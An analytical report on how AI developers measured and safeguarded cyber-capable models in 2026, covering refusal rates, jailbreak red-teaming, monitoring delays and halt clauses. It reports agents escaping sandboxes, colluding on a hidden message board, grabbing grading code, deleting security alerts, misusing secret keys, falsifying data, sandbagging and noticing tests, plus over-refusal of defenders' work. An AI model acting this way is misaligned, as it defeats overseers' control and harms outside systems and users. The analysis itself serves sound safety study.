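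OpenAI had a good reason to drop the old scores. It had calculated them by rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards on, an approach it later called flawed. A model that refused every hacking exercise would score zero and look harmless, although a single jailbreak might restore all its skills. Testing each safeguard separately is more sensible, but OpenAI could have done that and still published a limit on the remaining risk.

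### Google DeepMind's safety case

When a model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, the company develops safeguards against misuse and then assesses the risk that remains with them in place. It can consider how easily attackers get around the safeguards, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model externally.

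A model at this level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that releasing the model will not meaningfully raise the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. To support it, the developer might argue that refusals and classifiers stop most attackers, that monitors detect the others within a day, and that a day of help is not enough for an attack on that scale. If tests then showed that detection takes a week, a reviewer could see which part of the argument had failed, which a list of safeguards would not show.

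Google DeepMind requires these safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough protection against misuse by employees. It may also skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the risk.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold does not by itself require protection against a misaligned model. That requirement comes from a separate level for models that can understand their surroundings and evade basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the danger of high-risk internal use and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. A very good hacking model would probably reach this level too, since it would have to be good at staying hidden, but the policy does not guarantee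 that it would.

The table compares the duties at each stage.

| Policy | Training and testing | Use inside the company | Outside release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Security controls; safeguards against misalignment if use is large-scale | Safeguards against misuse |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; sufficient safeguards during development | Sufficient safeguards | Sufficient safeguards |
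| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Security level 2+ recommended | Security level 2+ recommended; no extra safeguards against misuse | Residual-risk assessment and safety case, accepted before release |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

### The other developers

No cyber threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires safeguards against cyber misuse, though Anthropic can choose to add them. Such a requirement might resemble its plans for preventing chemical and biological weapons misuse, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model weights. Anthropic also plans to report on its models' tendencies and its monitoring of them if misaligned AI could do serious damage in high-stakes settings. This plan could cover a model that hacks without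 permission, although the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published shorter sets of duties in 2025. Meta's framework calls for an end to development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and the company cannot reduce the risk. If a model would significantly help bring about such an outcome, Meta must not release it until the risk has fallen. Microsoft must carry out further review and add safeguards before it deploys a model rated High or Critical, and must pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Amazon commits not to deploy a model that crosses its threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Each company decides for itself what is appropriate or sufficient.

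### Why hacking is harder to guard than biology

Refusing detailed questions about making a pathogen more contagious does fairly little harm, because few people have a good reason to ask them. But programmers and security staff ask how to find and exploit software flaws every day, and refusing to answer can leave those flaws unrepaired.

The large number of legitimate requests also makes classifiers less useful. Suppose a developer receives a million security requests a day, of which 1,000 come from criminals. A classifier that blocks 95% of the criminal requests and 2% of the others would stop 950 criminal requests and 19,980 legitimate ones. About 21 of every 22 blocked requests would be legitimate. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive to block fewer legitimate requests, but it would then miss more criminal ones.

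Removing knowledge from the model also hinders defenders. A model without knowledge of memory errors will be bad at exploiting them, but also at fixing them and perhaps at writing safe code. OpenAI concedes that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely affecting defenders.

Some of the best protections are therefore outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum's list of safeguards includes "societal" ones, such as sharing threat information and supporting defensive research. If a hospital has already fixed a flaw, it matters much less whether a model will explain how to exploit it.

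### Trusted access

Trusted access is the main way around this problem, because the developer no longer has to guess each request's purpose from its wording. The developer gives a working exploit to a vetted security company that asks for one but refuses the same request from a stranger.

In 2023, before the current programmes began, OpenAI suggested limiting a model to trusted parties as one way to make release acceptable. Its current framework lists possible checks on identity and existing customer relationships, limits on each customer's use, and a gradual expansion to larger groups while the company watches for abuse.

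According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, OpenAI's programme for cyberdefenders was still a pilot in February 2026, and the company was offering credits for using its models. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

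Developers still need other safeguards after vetting users, including monitoring. An approved company may have a dishonest employee, or a criminal may steal one of its passwords. Attackers have a strong reason to seek access to a trusted account, because the model refuses fewer of its requests. If misuse does occur, developers can investigate a known company more easily than an anonymous account.

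The strongest objection to trusted access is that it favours the defenders with the most resources. A large bank has lawyers to complete the application and a security team to use the model. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no company, no customer record and no time for paperwork. A small hospital may not know that trusted access exists. These defenders could benefit greatly from a model that finds flaws, but they are likely to get it last. OpenAI admitted that it expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for legitimate defensive work.

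Small organisations can benefit from the model without having access to it. If a large software company uses it to find and repair a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer. But attackers can study the update to find the flaw and attack those who haven't installed it, and small organisations are often slow to update. OpenAI's plan to scan some open-source projects for free with its Aardvark tool serves volunteers better, since they get help without running a security programme, but it depends on OpenAI choosing the right projects.

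A short delay is easy to defend if the first users find and fix the most dangerous flaws during it. A long delay is harder to defend, particularly if other developers release similar models with fewer restrictions, because criminals would then have the ability while many small defenders were still waiting for approval.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers allow themselves to weaken safeguards if a rival offers a similar model with less protection. OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

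Google DeepMind's allowance has fewer conditions. When the company assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether another public model is equally capable but less well protected, because releasing its own model would then probably add little risk. It may also lower its recommended security level if similar models have weaker security. It does not promise to announce either adjustment or to keep its security stronger than the other developer's.

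OpenAI's conditions may also be easier to avoid than they look. Even when the marginal-risk clause doesn't apply, the Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models and safeguards in deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. It could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection in an ordinary decision, without the public announcement that the clause requires.

The case for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can switch models. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, and one developer stops 95% of harmful requests while the other stops 10%. Most criminals will use the second model, so the first developer's safeguards will prevent few attacks while still inconveniencing its honest customers, including defenders.

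Anthropic uses a similar argument to explain why it will not commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry. If careful developers paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. It expects to carry out some plans whatever others do, but promises to follow its stricter recommendations only when it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. OpenAI, by contrast, starts from its own standard and may lower it if a rival is careless, so customers can expect the full safeguards by default.

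The objection is that one careless company can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, but in the example above it could do so by stopping just 11% of harmful requests. Its promise not to increase the overall risk should prevent such a large cut in safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase. Several developers could each conclude that weakening their own safeguards made little difference, while together they gave attackers many more models to choose from.

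Attackers also can't count on a rival's poorly safeguarded model remaining available. The rival might fix its safeguards, ban the attackers or withdraw the model, and a company that had relaxed its own rules would then be their easiest option. The argument for relaxing the rules is stronger if anyone can download the rival model's weights, because nobody can take those copies back.

Even then, the argument applies only to misuse and theft. A criminal who can download an equally good model has little reason to steal or jailbreak OpenAI's, but a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into someone's computers. Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI's clause would let the company lower all its cyber safeguards, including those that keep its own models under control.

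## Whether safeguards can be shown to work before release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for releasing a High or Critical model. Nobody can check such a claim directly because the true failure rates are unknown, so the developer has to argue from tests. Even a safeguard that has stopped every attack so far may not have faced a strong one.

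OpenAI makes this argument in its Safeguards Report. The company has to match each threat with safeguards, choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it must reach, and assess the remaining risk. The table shows how much of this OpenAI published for Astra, mostly in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Step | What OpenAI published | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Three disasters: a self-spreading exploit, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance | Whether the list is complete |
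| Safeguard | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, vetting, bans | Whether one trick could defeat several layers |
| Measured effect | Test scores for many of the safeguards | Whether the scores carry over to real use |
| Remaining risk | A conclusion that it is low enough | Nearly everything |

The public summary gives no probability for any of the three disasters. It also omits the scores that the safeguards had to reach, although the framework calls for them. OpenAI left out some details because they might help attackers. That is a good reason to hide how a monitor works, but a weak one for hiding a pass mark. An attacker who already knows that Astra refused 91.5% of certain prompts would learn little from knowing that the pass mark was, say, 90%.

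Because the standard relies so heavily on judgement, it matters who is judging. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of the Astra system card, resigned from OpenAI and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His resignation makes it harder to accept the final judgement on trust, though it doesn't show that any figure in the card is wrong.

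OpenAI has since made the argument more formal. In November 2026, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model works as an agent must now have an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries in which a failure can kill people or destroy property. However, if a needed probability is unknown, a safety case can't provide it.

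### Refusing hostile requests

OpenAI tested refusals on a fixed set of prompts written by AI models it had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The margins of error are about three and five percentage points respectively, so the difference is not due to chance.

Part of the gap between Sol's and Astra's scores is due to the choice of prompts. The attackers were looking for weaknesses in older models, which partly explains Sol's low score, and a prompt that exploits one of Sol's weaknesses may not work on Astra. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose work it had not used in training, to check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it was trained on. But it published only one score for both halves. An average of 91.5% could mean about the same score on each, or 99% on the familiar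 half and 84% on the unfamiliar one.

Cyber was also Astra's weakest category, probably because a request to attack a computer looks more like legitimate work than a request for a weapon does. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence.

### What happens after ten attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. That chance passes 50% at the eighth attempt and reaches 99% at about the fiftieth. To keep it below 5% over 100 attempts, a model would have to refuse 99.95% of the time.

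This calculation shows why small failure rates matter, but for several reasons 59% is not the chance that a real criminal gets help from Astra.

The prompts were unusually hostile. A criminal who just asks for an exploit would presumably succeed less often than an AI system built to find jailbreaks. A patient expert who adapts to each refusal might succeed more often. OpenAI ran another test for that case, in which the attacker reads Astra's answers and changes tactics. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

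The 8.5% also measures only the model itself, because OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that check requests and replies in its products. If a filter independently caught 90% of what got past the model, the success rate would fall to 0.85% per attempt and about 8% over ten attempts. Real filters are not fully independent, since a disguise that gets past the model may also get past a filter that checks the same text.

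The attempts are also not independent. If 8.5% of prompts always work and the rest never do, someone who sends the same prompt ten times still has only an 8.5% chance. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests without being redesigned, will probably succeed on nearly every attempt after that. Bans also lower an attacker's chance of success, from 59% over ten attempts to 36% if OpenAI closes the account after five, unless the attacker can open another.

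For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single unsafe answer getting past safeguards, because it expects that a weapon-maker would need repeated help. That reasoning applies less well to hacking, where one answer might contain a complete working exploit.

### Attacking the safeguards on purpose

OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time just to run the models under attack. Old jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the search found new ones that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI's testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules.

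Four private organisations then looked for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. The capability condition is sensible because a model too confused to write an exploit poses little danger. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts the four made or how long they searched, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

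OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. The most useful figure would therefore be the time or money needed to find one. OpenAI suggests this measure in its framework ("success per resources"), but the system card gives only the amount spent.

Two outside groups produced figures that are easier to interpret, though neither tested requests for hacking help. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra read while working. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27% for Sol. Because this estimate covers all 15 attempts, readers don't have to guess how far the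 attempts depend on one another.

### Testing for unauthorised attacks

Refusal tests show little about whether a model will attack something without being asked. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark those agents had been taking. In the systems around the exercise, it planted honeypots, tempting targets from which a model could steal answers it had failed to find. Without its cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in about 56% of runs. Astra never attacked them, although it solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time and so had good reason to look for a shortcut.

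Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added caveats about how well this result predicts behaviour in new situations. It had not trained Astra on imitations of the honeypot test, but it had penalised cheating in other tasks, so the result of zero is some evidence that Astra applied that training to a new case. However, the test covered only two planted services during unusually difficult exercises, and OpenAI warned that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

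Other results support that warning. When Astra ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. In one of the Astra cases, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

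AISI got the most worrying result when it simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets, including open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

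The AISI test resembles the honeypot test, yet Astra misbehaved in 12% of runs on one and in none on the other. A perfect score in one scenario is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in another. The clearer rules reduced the attacks by a factor of 30, but a developer can't count on every customer to write clear rules.

Evaluation awareness makes all these results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, AISI's result is less alarming, but its good scores are also less reassuring if it behaves well only when it suspects a test.

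Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra voiced such suspicions in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo had only three days to run its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

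OpenAI tried to answer this objection by excluding the coding tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement, but the method misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

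Some failures appear only when a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and better monitoring. This is a good argument for releasing models in stages, and it is evidence that a developer can finish its tests and still not know how a model will fail.

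### Monitoring as a race against time

A monitor can compensate for some of these gaps, but only if OpenAI can detect an attack, review it and stop it before it does damage. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced staged monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing. It allows 30 minutes for an alert and another 30 for staff to clear the most serious alerts or pause the work. Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November for its research jobs, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

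If everyone meets these targets, the whole process takes about an hour from when a detector flags something. If the detectors miss an attack, the speed of the later stages makes no difference.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough. This is encouraging, although OpenAI had studied the attack before it built the system.

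A real incident in September is better evidence because it was unplanned. The barrier that should have kept a model in training offline failed, and the model used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring worked, flagging this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

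Faster attacks are harder for monitors to catch. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to develop one new exploit and 29 hours to develop another, which gives a monitor plenty of time. But using a finished exploit may take seconds, so monitors have to catch the preparation, when the model's work may look much like ordinary security research.

Monitoring is also weaker in some of OpenAI's products than in its research systems. It runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each action first, so OpenAI accepts that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Some requests from outside software carry nothing that links them to earlier ones. The monitor can flag such a request, but it can't check the whole sequence or pause the task.

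CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system to stop a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### The cost to legitimate users

False alarms matter more under a rule that tells staff to pause when in doubt. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly issues a top-priority alert for one in 1,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day and have half an hour to clear each. They would either stop a lot of legitimate work or learn to dismiss alerts quickly, which would defeat the monitor's purpose.

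OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security and long-running agent tasks, which are the most disruptive to lose.

Refusals hinder defenders more. Security teams often build a proof of concept, a demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw, to decide which repairs are most urgent. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders. For authorised practice attacks on a client's systems, it completed 7.4% with ordinary access and 76.9% with Daybreak Blue.

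A developer can always improve its model's refusal score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. OpenAI suspects this happened with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that refused 87.5% of the hostile cyber prompts but may also refuse more legitimate requests. SecureBio avoided this problem by testing both dangerous and harmless biology requests. Astra refused more of the dangerous requests than Sol did, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol.

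## Whether safeguards were ready when thresholds were crossed in 2026

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs to know in advance that a model will require them. Lead time is the interval between a warning that a threshold is near and the crossing of that threshold. If a company starts work on the day of the warning and needs ten weeks to build a monitoring system and four to test it, it needs fourteen weeks of lead time. With only eight, it must either hold the model back for six weeks or go ahead with unfinished safeguards.

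When a developer has little time to prepare safeguards, delaying a model's release helps only if the safeguards are due at release, as OpenAI's safeguards against misuse are at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, so they are due as soon as a model in training reaches that level. The company may not notice this until its next round of tests.

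Public warnings only roughly indicate when work on safeguards began, because a developer can start before it tells anyone. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal rating. The intervals below therefore show how much notice outsiders got, and OpenAI may have had more.

| Case | Public warning | Model treated as dangerous | General release | Interval |
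|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 10 December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | Same day | 57 days from warning to release |
| OpenAI, Critical | 7 August 2026 | Astra, 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, with advanced cyber work restricted | 27 days from warning to release |
| Anthropic, no cyber threshold | None required | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | June 2026, in a safer version | About two months from restricted to general release |

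### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability. It came seven weeks after GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI had predicted in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would reach that level, which gave a lead time of about eleven weeks, or eight counting from the public warning in December.

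OpenAI says the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of intensive work. The eleven weeks after it first made the prediction are barely long enough to fit that description, so the company had probably started work by the time it made the prediction. Its framework calls for starting that early, and doing so left enough time for a first version of the safeguards.

The rating was a close call. OpenAI used the same three tests as in December, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the company's pass marks on all of them. On capture-the-flag exercises it only equalled GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three runs out of 102. Consistency was the skill OpenAI had found lacking in GPT-5.2-Codex, which suggests the pass mark lay between the two scores.

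GPT-5.3-Codex improved more on the simulated networks, solving 12 of 15, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program, work out its flaw and attack the server. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, the model's first attempts set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not planned this route and closed it afterwards.

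In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2. It solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test in which a model has to plan an attack with several stages and recover when something goes wrong. These results support OpenAI's decision to describe the High rating as a precaution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

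OpenAI released the model with four kinds of protection. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a two-stage monitor checked conversations for signs of hacking. Accounts received strikes for suspicious behaviour, and experts reviewed the worst cases. OpenAI also ran a trusted access programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that the monitor sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

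Trusted access was a weaker barrier than its name suggests, because any logged-in user had the model's stronger cyber abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. If the refusals and the monitor also failed, a criminal who needed only one exploit might have got it before having to do so. The February safeguards were ready on time, but they were a first attempt, and OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each major launch since.

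All four were also aimed at malicious users, so they offered little protection against a model that attacked someone during OpenAI's own tests. A watchdog group alleged that the release broke California's AI safety law, which OpenAI denies (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had to make a similar decision in April 2026 without a cyber threshold to guide it. It judged that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released a safer version to the public. Dianne Penn, one of the company's heads of product, said at the launch that it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra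 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Defenders therefore had about two months with Mythos before the general public got a version of it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its August warning. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's selected customers were already using Mythos during those two months.

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. A jump of this size is a serious problem for anyone who plans by lead time. A company that had extrapolated from earlier models would have expected this ability around November and might have scheduled its safeguards for the autumn. Seven months is more than twice OpenAI's whole lead time before its first High model.

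Mythos shows that a developer can hold a model back without a rule requiring it to. Anthropic gave up sales to do so, and its restriction lasted longer than OpenAI's delay of Astra. But its customers were relying on its judgement, because nobody outside the company could have predicted the restriction from its Responsible Scaling Policy or checked whether the June version had met a fixed standard. That February, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them.

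### Break-ins during testing

The OpenAI agents that escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's staff said at a security conference in August that the agents had been working together for months and that employees had not known about the board.

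OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This reflects a basic difficulty with matching safeguards to capability, because OpenAI had to decide how closely to monitor the model before it had finished the tests that would show how much monitoring was needed.

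As part of the testing procedure, OpenAI also switched off the safeguards that protect its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. But it had a good reason to switch them off, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

As a result, a model is probably most dangerous during a capability test, when it has hacking tools, instructions to attack something, and little tendency to refuse. Safety then depends entirely on containment and monitoring, which have to be ready before the first test. That test may come months before release, so a developer that measures its lead time to the release date is using the wrong deadline for these safeguards.

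OpenAI's framework lists this danger among the risks of a High model, which could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors and so undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Something like this happened on a small scale on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed the settings of the test and retrieved private grading code. But the framework did not clearly require safeguards against misalignment during a test.

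Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between late July and early September, in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models did not need to escape, because the testers had told them they were in a simulation but had accidentally given them internet access, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also notes. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

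Anthropic's cases are less alarming as evidence of what models can do, because someone had mistakenly left access open, but more worrying because that kind of mistake is easy to make. One wrong network setting on a test machine can harm an outsider, even if the company has spent a year improving its models' refusals.

### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It had rated its preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The warning left no time to prepare the safeguards that are due during development, because Astra might already have had the ability when OpenAI issued it.

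The best evidence that those safeguards were not ready is OpenAI's announcement that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Some Astra work had therefore been running under weaker controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold for the same reason.

OpenAI tested Astra for a few more weeks and rated it Critical on 1 September. The first piece of evidence was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI suspected that it was partly relying on memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

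OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test. In another new test, the targets were programs similar to those in OpenAI's internal systems, and nearly all of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and Sol into one.

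In the most realistic tests, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of a well-protected operating system. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra found new flaws in both products. Its first successful attack on the browser was against a version that lacked some of the public release's protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack, and it broke the public release after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it used an ordinary user's account to gain full control of the machine, so an attacker would first have needed access to such an account.

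It is debatable whether all this meets the definition of Critical, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Astra solved nine of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none seven months earlier. I think OpenAI was right to apply the rating, because waiting for proof on many more systems would have meant developing the model for longer without the safeguards it probably needed.

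OpenAI was better prepared to safeguard Astra's release than its development. It had already built refusals, classifiers and account checks for earlier models, and it could delay the launch while it improved them.

Even so, 27 days left little time for outside testing. AISI could not complete its tests of how well Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent. More testing was desirable because OpenAI had found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test and hide it, concealed this much better than Sol did. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. It released the model partly because other tests showed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. OpenAI said it would not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit without new evidence of good behaviour, but the system card does not specify the limit.

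### How OpenAI applied the halt clause

OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified a Critical standard of safeguards. The company paused a good deal of work in the summer of 2026, but never all of it. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

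| Date in 2026 | Paused or delayed | Continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which the strongest models could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Code execution in a more limited and secure form, fairly soon afterwards |
| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra work that did |
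| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run; many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, product work |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 3 September | Wider access to advanced cyber work | General release of Astra |

OpenAI's two-week pause, which it dates to the Hugging Face incident, covered several models. The halt was a separate, narrower response to the possible Critical rating. On 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the paused work as a specific slice of high-risk training and testing.

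The clause arguably applied on 7 August, even though OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. (Some coverage, including Forlini's, treated the rating as settled before OpenAI did.) In February, OpenAI had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because that model might be High, and it would be strange to take less care at the more dangerous level. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

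OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied. The halt is supposed to end when adequate standards exist, and on 18 August OpenAI published a list of requirements for isolation and monitoring. Models also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. OpenAI held back its largest training run until the new requirements were in place, accepted delays to its research, and told the White House of its plans without being asked.

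OpenAI also had to continue some work to improve the safeguards. A company can't find out whether a monitor works on Astra without running Astra, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. This is a stronger reason for the tests than for the training, though OpenAI says the smaller training runs also helped it study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

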